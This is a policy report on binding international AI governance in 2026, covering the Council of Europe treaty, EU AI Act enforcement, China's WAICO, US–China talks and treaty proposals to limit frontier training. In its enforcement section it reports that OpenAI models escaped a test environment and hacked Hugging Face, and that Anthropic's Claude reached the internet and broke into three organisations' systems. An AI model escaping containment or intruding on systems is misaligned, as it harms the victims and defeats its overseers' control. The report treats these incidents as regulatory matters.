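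The treaty does not bind anyone yet. Under its text (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty takes effect three to four months after these conditions are met. Even if enough signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

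Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures." Norway declared that it would apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what companies in Europe already have to do.

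The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use with few duties under the treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

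Enforcement is weak too. Within two years of joining, parties must report on what they have done, and each must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. A conference of the parties can make recommendations, but no court can rule on a breach, and a party can leave with three to four months' notice. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention would have high obligation but low precision and low delegation.

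The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" in explaining why ratification has been slow, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He argues that a government gains a reputation for supporting the treaty as soon as it signs, while ratifying takes parliamentary time and would create a conference whose interpretations might later restrict what the government can do at home. He adds that signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies.

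The delay is not yet unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, entered into force about 31 months after it opened for signature, and the AI convention will not have been open that long until April 2027.

There is no sign that the convention has drawn governments away from the summits. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Countries that did not help write it can join only after it is in force and only by invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent, as under the Budapest Convention.

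### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The EU AI Act is a law, not a treaty, but its 27 member states fit the definition of a binding bloc. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the Act's main duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
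- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from these extra duties.

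The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

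The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later. It can now evaluate models and restrict their market access, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, far above the maximum for a violation of California's law.

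Brookings reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, by 16 months through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's AI Office used these powers within a month, sending its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published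 adequate summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The second set suggests that many companies had done little about the transparency rules a year after they began, though the transition period may have covered some of their models.

In the summer, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. A testing partner had set up the environment incorrectly, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The European Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their answers on 24 November.

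In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the answers, and it has not imposed a penalty.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), lawyers dispute that it does. Some argue that the law applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market.

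People familiar with the case made a somewhat different argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Under the official's interpretation, regulators could act only after an escape. If developers also had to assess risks properly during research, regulators could enforce that duty before anything went wrong.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government will respond. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In 2012 the threat of retaliation led the EU to suspend its charge on foreign airlines, and a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar dispute.

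### Has the Act changed what foreign developers do?

The leading American developers have signed the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions. Several companies also published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached (see the previous section). These are signs of influence, but it is unclear how much was due to the EU rather than California, and how much the companies would have done anyway.

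CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six US state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the companies' Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a written safety framework, its publication (sometimes with parts removed), risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

The Seoul commitments came more than a year before the Code, so this agreement cannot simply be credited to Europe. CSIS describes governments and companies influencing one another. The EU rules cover more models than any of the state laws and add risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state bills concentrate on catastrophes, which they define by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

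Those differences are a better test of European influence. If American developers began assessing manipulation risks for models they did not sell in Europe, and no American law required it, the EU Act would be a likely cause. Shared features, such as a published framework, can't show this influence because several governments ask for them.

European governments have not treated the Act as a replacement for wider talks. The EU spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. In November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not bind the EU's governments, but suggests that many people who support European regulation do not think it is enough.

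### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026). A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The number of founding members has since risen to 38.

According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation and global governance and aim to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua describes aims and principles but mentions no duty to test models, limit training or punish a breach. None of WAICO's reported tasks would limit a member's own AI development either.

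UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing on 16 July, ten days after opening the UN's dialogue in Geneva. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

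Guterres's presence is evidence that the UN's leadership did not want to treat WAICO as a rival. But a Secretary-General has diplomatic reasons to welcome any organisation that promises to support the UN, so his presence does not show that the two organisations will avoid interfering with each other's work.

Participants in a Brookings discussion a week later, however, noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The discussion was anonymous, so readers can't tell who held this view or what interest they had in it.

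The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, which concerns supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began with a non-binding declaration in December 2025 and had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. Participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what it offers, but said that many signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models. The US government gave them reason to worry in June, when it used its export control powers to temporarily block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

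Pax Silica can appeal to governments that fear losing access, even though its founding declaration does not bind them. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that countries do not yet have to choose between them.

### Fifteen AI bodies compared

Guey and colleagues examined WAICO's place among other AI institutions in a draft of June 2026, a month before the signing. They chose fifteen prominent bodies and texts and scored each from public documents. One score measures how broad the membership is, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another counts how many of five features a body has: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how much each text emphasises various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores:

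orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

For example, a text with scores of 1 for sovereignty, 1 for development, 0.5 for openness, 0.5 for safety and 0 for rights would have an orientation of 2.

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Organisational features |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
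| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

*Selected scores. Source: Guey and colleagues.*

Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined membership open to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed for a role that no established organisation fills. They think it is most likely to help developing countries agree on common positions and take them to larger forums. This would give the UN more to discuss without taking over its work.

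The gap that WAICO fills is narrower than this conclusion suggests. UNESCO's Recommendation is also open to all and scores only half a point lower than the 2023 initiative, so a small change in scoring could make their scores equal. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the cases differently and that they did not formally test how consistent the scoring was. They also chose the two main dimensions in advance, and their fifteen cases are a small part of a field with more than a hundred institutions.

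The count of organisational features does not measure legal force. The Council of Europe convention scores 4 although it is not yet in force.

The draft also contained three predictions: that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that it would share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The absence of Western members fits the first and third predictions. But the small number of African founders is awkward for an organisation that presents itself as a response to developing countries' needs.

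### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second round never took place after the Trump administration came to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at meetings in May, September and November 2026.

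In Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to restart the dialogue, but they described its purpose differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He also said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead, and that it would spread American practices and values to the world. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch talks between governments, and that both countries should promote AI's development as well as its governance.

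The American version was about a shared threat from others. In the Chinese version, two major AI powers had a joint responsibility, and China did not accept American leadership.

After the September meeting, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue largely repeated the promise from May, but the channel was more specific. It could help in a crisis, for instance if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials needed to find out whether anyone had ordered the attack.

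The accounts differed again after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Without a common text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken a commitment.

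### Can two powers weaken wider forums without a treaty?

Brookings reports that the UN's scientific panel found the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If both governments applied the same informal rule to their own companies, it would cover most frontier training even if no other country agreed. States already coordinate their domestic controls this way, without a treaty, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

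The two powers have already taken some attention away from wider forums. Presidents handled AI at the bilateral meetings, while the United States sent only a White House adviser to speak at the UN dialogue. But the American government had rejected global governance of AI before the talks resumed in May, so the talks did not cause its low interest in the UN. The reported results are also too limited to show that the two powers have taken over any forum's work. The talks have produced a dialogue, an incident channel and statements of intent, but no published rule for testing or training models.

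Governments can also easily abandon informal talks, as the gap after 2024 showed. A government could still leave a treaty, but a new administration would at least have to announce its withdrawal.

Closer cooperation between the United States and China could help the UN. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. For example, the two governments could agree on a format for reporting incidents and then offer it to the UN, which would give the UN something useful to adopt. But if they shared reports only with each other, other countries would have less reason to expect useful information from the UN.

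### Which of these is a binding bloc on frontier AI?

| Arrangement | Members | Status in December 2026 | Duties on frontier developers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Treaty, not in force; one ratification | Left largely to each party | None |
| EU AI Act | 27 states | Law in force; enforcement since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Fines and limits on market access |
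| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty; China the first to approve it | None reported | None reported |
| US–China talks | Two states | Non-binding | None reported | None reported |

*Sources: Council of Europe, Dutch Treaty Database, Arab48, Stan, Xinhua.*

The EU AI Act is the only one of these agreements that is binding in substance as well as form. It imposes specific duties on the companies that build the most advanced models, and a regulator can punish those that fail to comply. But the Act regulates developers mainly through their access to the European market and does not cap how powerful a model may become. Most frontier training takes place in the United States and China, and the Commission has not yet won a case against a developer from either country.

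The Act also can't add countries the way the Montreal Protocol did. A country outside Europe can copy the law or write its own, but it can't join without becoming part of the EU's legal system. Governments that want a say in common rules for frontier AI therefore still need another forum to negotiate them.

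## Proposals for a binding bloc of states

No group of governments has agreed to limit the training of frontier models, but several detailed plans describe how one could. They differ most on the role of China, which is a founding member in some plans and the main country to exclude in others.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, under which governments would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet international safety standards. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of advanced chips to spread safety rules. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a similar coalition of democracies.

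*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a milder treaty that would pause only models that inspectors judged too dangerous. Other plans start with middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but far behind the United States and China.

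| Design | Founders | Central duty | Trigger | Verification | Treatment of outsiders | Route to wider membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Any willing states | License and regulate developers | Training above about 10^24 operations | An international body certifies each state | Restrictions on trade in AI products | Outsiders adopt the standards to regain trade |
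| Chips for Peace | United States and democratic allies | Regulate frontier AI and share its benefits | Dangerous capabilities found in tests | Inspections and peer reviews | No advanced chips or large-scale cloud computing | Aid; open to most states that accept the rules |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies | Test frontier models; share chips | A computing threshold | Independent tests under national law | No chips or chipmaking equipment for adversaries | Less aligned states join once they meet the standards |
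| US–China-led agreement | United States and China | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Approval above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 | Chip tracking and inspectors on site | No AI chips; sanctions and, at the extreme, sabotage | Access to computing; pressure from the founders |
| Conditional treaty | A group that includes the United States and China | Audit models and pause dangerous ones | A threshold set by safety institutes | Chip sales records, remote monitoring, inspections | Possible trade restrictions | Trade and shared benefits |
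| Middle-power coalition | States other than the United States and China | Prevent superintelligence | Members reach 20% of world output and population | Borrowed from a wider treaty | Export controls, rising to economic isolation | Growing cost of staying out |

*Main sources: Scholefield and colleagues, O'Keefe, Amodei, Scher and colleagues.*

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN scientific panel's figures in the previous section. A coalition of democracies would have between 75% and 85%, and middle powers acting alone would have at most 10%. These figures cover only who has the computers, however, and some middle powers are much more important as makers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

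### Certification backed by trade

Scholefield and colleagues describe a design by Trager and colleagues in which an International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries that enforce them. A certified government would require firms to get a licence before training a model above the threshold. Cloud companies could then refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed customers. The organisation could be part of the UN, an independent intergovernmental body or a non-governmental one, and it could work without a treaty.

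To be certified, a government would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The Montreal Protocol used a similar threat, and Trager and colleagues also drew on findings by Hoffman's team about trade and enforcement.

Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive could be powerful if the United States and China adopted such an agreement. Without them, the trade restriction could hurt members more than outsiders. If European and Asian governments certified one another but the United States did not qualify, they would have to restrict the American models that their own companies use. They would probably face heavy pressure to certify the United States anyway, as the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when they made an exception for India.

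### A coalition of democracies

O'Keefe proposes that members of the bloc commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

Regulation would start with tests for dangerous capabilities. Models without such capabilities would remain a matter for national law, while dangerous models could need safeguards or tighter limits on their release. Benefits for members could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity, training or cash. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

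This threat is serious because the supply chain is concentrated. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of its value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The standards would not directly bind states. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, members would review one another, and a country that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of its chips. The Financial Action Task Force works in much the same way, except that its leverage is access to banks rather than computing power.

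Amodei would add mutual defence, cooperation on job losses and a ban on using AI for repression. At home, members would require independent tests of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. But each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the coalition would be binding only if members turned their promises into law or a treaty.

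Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the tighter export controls its chief executive recommends. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

The most direct criticism is that the dangers do not stop at the coalition's border. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. Verification also requires access to wherever the risks are, including countries the members distrust. Ryan contrasts the plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

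Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and argues that even a partial coalition would put democracies in the best position to contain hostile governments. O'Keefe would keep membership open to most states willing to follow the rules, and relies on export controls and better security to keep others from getting dangerous models. These measures could slow a rival down, but they would not show the coalition what the rival was building. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a dangerous model could quickly spread inside the coalition.

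Ryan also objects that the countries most exposed to these risks would have no part in writing the rules. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime met resistance for the same reason. O'Keefe's plan deals with the problem better because countries due to receive help would take the lead in defining that help and have a say in the whole agreement from the beginning.

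Ryan's alternative is a UN process on verification and a body with broad international backing that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be more legitimate, but harder to reconcile with the US government's rejection of global AI governance. Ryan acknowledges that verification has failed before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, after a decade of work. Ryan treats this as a reason to start designing better checks early.

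Exclusion could also lead to a rival bloc. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe expects it to offer other countries technology with fewer conditions. China could make these offers through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries that could get good enough chips from China would lose less by staying out of the coalition.

O'Keefe's answer is to make the shared benefits ambitious enough to compete. But generous help is risky, because a country could accept chips or copies of models and then leave the bloc with them. Giving countries access to models that run on members' computers would be safer, since members could withdraw it. Countries might find such access less attractive for the same reason, especially after the United States blocked two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

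O'Keefe does not require members to be democracies, and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. Amodei's version would be harder to open to China, because it combines safety rules with a military alliance and a plan to outcompete authoritarian governments. China would be unlikely to trust safety inspections by a group with those aims.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

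Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use.

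The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by the time of writing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that many. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

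Governments would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations and would need about two years for one of 10^24, so an owner of a few unmonitored chips could not easily break the main limit.

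Better methods would gradually weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, which 16 chips could perform in a week. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, and this ban is its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a long halt last.

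An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Either country could veto the decisions of a technical body, which would track chips and propose new limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

The Council's small size has a theoretical advantage, because two players can sustain cooperation more easily than a larger group. But it also gives every other country the grievance that damaged the Budapest Convention, on a subject that matters far more. The draft lets the Council add members and invite other states into its discussions, but does not give any other state a right to a seat.

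MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits only if both governments see superintelligence as that threat. Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

### Would the two powers sign it, and could they stop everyone else?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that the United States has any reason to sign an AI treaty. Most frontier developers are American, so Washington can regulate them through its own laws without making concessions. It might want military bases, factories or help with export controls from its allies, but not their help in regulating AI. Leicht expects narrow bilateral deals at most.

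This account works well for a government that wants to regulate products at home, but less well for one that wants to stop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese developers would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. An American president who believed superintelligence was dangerous would therefore need China to pause too, and later the rest of the world. The disagreement is mostly about whether a president will come to believe in the danger.

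The US–China talks of 2026 are closer to the bilateral deals Leicht expected than to the treaty. They also show that AI risk can reach both presidents' agendas, which seemed less likely when Leicht wrote. The MIRI paper suggests using such openings to build up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Inspection is the main obstacle on the Chinese side. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Leicht thinks both powers would lose too much by allowing inspection, since each increasingly treats its best models as strategic assets.

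Under the draft treaty, inspectors could review sensitive code and data on site under supervision, with a record of what they looked at, but could not take storage devices away. They would see only fairly small training runs, because the treaty would ban large ones. However, they would initially need continuing physical access to data centres, including those running each country's most advanced existing models. An inspector from a rival government is also more worrying than one from a neutral body. Chips that can report their own use without revealing anything else would help, but Scher and colleagues say this technology is at an early stage.

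MIRI argues that if the United States and China both agreed, a country outside the treaty could not get enough chips to continue the banned work, because almost every important supplier is in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan, and China would be on the same side. Members would also refuse to buy AI services from non-members, and could prosecute researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work. Poorer countries that joined would receive technical help and access to members' computers.

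If a country still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* argues that a clear procedure is safer than leaving frightened governments to decide on their own whether to take military action. Such a procedure might also make military action easier to justify. The draft would at least make leaving harder than it was for the states that left the landmine treaty. A departing country would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face sanctions or worse if it then raced to build superintelligence.

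Any fixed limit on computing power also risks becoming outdated while states negotiate it. Even the landmine ban, a fast treaty, took 29 months. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit chosen at the start of such a negotiation would, by the end, allow models with abilities that had originally needed 14 times the limit. Negotiators could revise the number, but each revision would mean renegotiating the agreement.

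### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow frontier training to continue under supervision. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check each company's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

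This proposal asks less of the two powers than a halt would, since a developer with a safe model could carry on. It also uses existing institutions. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that governments can share such work, though these were voluntary tests by close allies.

The treaty depends heavily on the quality of the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are weak. Small changes in how a tester words a question can change the result, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous situation. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute would therefore often have to order a pause, at great cost to a national company, on evidence the company could reasonably dispute.

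Governments would also have a conflict of interest. An institute might get full access only to models from its own country, so the United States, for example, would have to trust a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. International inspectors could reduce the suspicion, but using them would again raise China's objection to outside access. The MIRI draft partly avoids disputes over test results by banning all training runs above a fixed size.

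Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising ways to attract members. They describe penalties for outsiders in less detail than the MIRI draft does. Penalties matter less at first for a treaty that needs both the United States and China from the start, because the two largest potential outsiders would already be members.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some campaigners want states to form a binding bloc without waiting for the United States or China. In one proposal, middle powers would sign an agreement that took effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would respond together, first with stronger export controls and eventually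 with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, which other governments would certainly dispute.

The bloc's founders would hope that, as it grew, each superpower would see joining as a way to restrain the other. The last superpower outside the bloc would then face the rest of the world alone.

The population requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than 10% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large countries to join. Neither requirement measures how much of frontier AI the coalition covers, so unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, its members could start with almost none of the activity they wanted to control.

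Leicht argues that middle powers have no leverage and know less about AI than the governments they would need to restrain. The great powers might also see any such plan as an attempt to catch up. The claim about leverage goes too far, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold important positions in the chip supply chain. But using that leverage would be risky for countries that depend on American technology and military protection. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, but these would make governments more cautious about joining. Europe's charge on foreign airlines shows how quickly a threat of retaliation can change a plan, even when the law is already in force.

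Forethought, a research organisation, recommends almost the opposite strategy. It argues that the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, and that middle powers should offer their help in return for a better position. This strategy fits the middle powers' current alliances better, but it would support the race that the binding coalition is meant to stop.

Little research examines how middle powers regulate the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that work on these countries has grown quickly but mostly concerns AI in general. A coalition would be more credible if its members already regulated the most capable models at home.

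### Does a binding agreement need a crisis?

Writing for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that none of this is likely under present conditions. The United States does not want international limits on its industry, China will not open its models to inspectors, and middle powers care more about access to AI than about regulating it. Private companies hold most of the information that governments would need. In their view, better-designed summits cannot solve these problems, and rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable, such as a failure of financial markets or an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target.

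They examine three earlier crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** More than $2 trillion in assets disappeared, and all the major economies had failing banks at the same time. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board from an older body, and agreed on Basel III, a set of stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say.
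- **WannaCry, 2017.** This malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but there was little international change, because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.
- **COVID-19.** The pandemic caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly went their own way. The World Health Organization could not enforce a common response, and the later Pandemic Agreement left important matters vague or voluntary.

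Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. By this standard, an AI failure that froze banks in New York and Shanghai would be more likely to lead to an agreement than an attack each government could blame on the other.

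The cases support the need for preparation better than they support the claim about binding agreements. Only the financial crisis produced strong new international rules, and those rules, known as Basel III, are not a treaty. Governments apply them through their own banking laws, much as they do with the Financial Action Task Force's standards. A better example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly. It led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate them.

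Binding treaties do not always require a sudden crisis. The landmine ban followed years of steady casualties and campaigning. The Montreal Protocol is a mixed case, since its framework treaty came before the alarm about the ozone hole. Serious incidents also do not always lead to a treaty. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident prompted European investigations but no treaty.

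Leicht also expects governments to act mainly after something has gone wrong, and warns that hurried agreements can be bad. Both Leicht and the Chatham House team therefore recommend drafting short agreements in advance that leaders can use in parts. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added another group of chemicals, HFCs, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years, and governments agreed once there was enough political support, without a disaster to prompt them.

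The full MIRI treaty would be difficult to adopt in this way because it depends on finding chips, training inspectors and restricting research. Its rules on registering large chip clusters could work separately, and so could the conditional treaty's requirement to let safety institutes test the largest models.

### Effects on the AI summits

How much a bloc would take from the summits depends on which of their subjects it covered.

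A US–China-led agreement would take over almost everything the summits once tried to do about frontier training. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would set binding limits for everyone, replacing the voluntary risk thresholds promised at Seoul. The New Delhi summit did not discuss such limits, so the agreement would displace little current work, but the Geneva summit would have less reason to return to the subject. Most of the summits' work on skills and adoption would continue.

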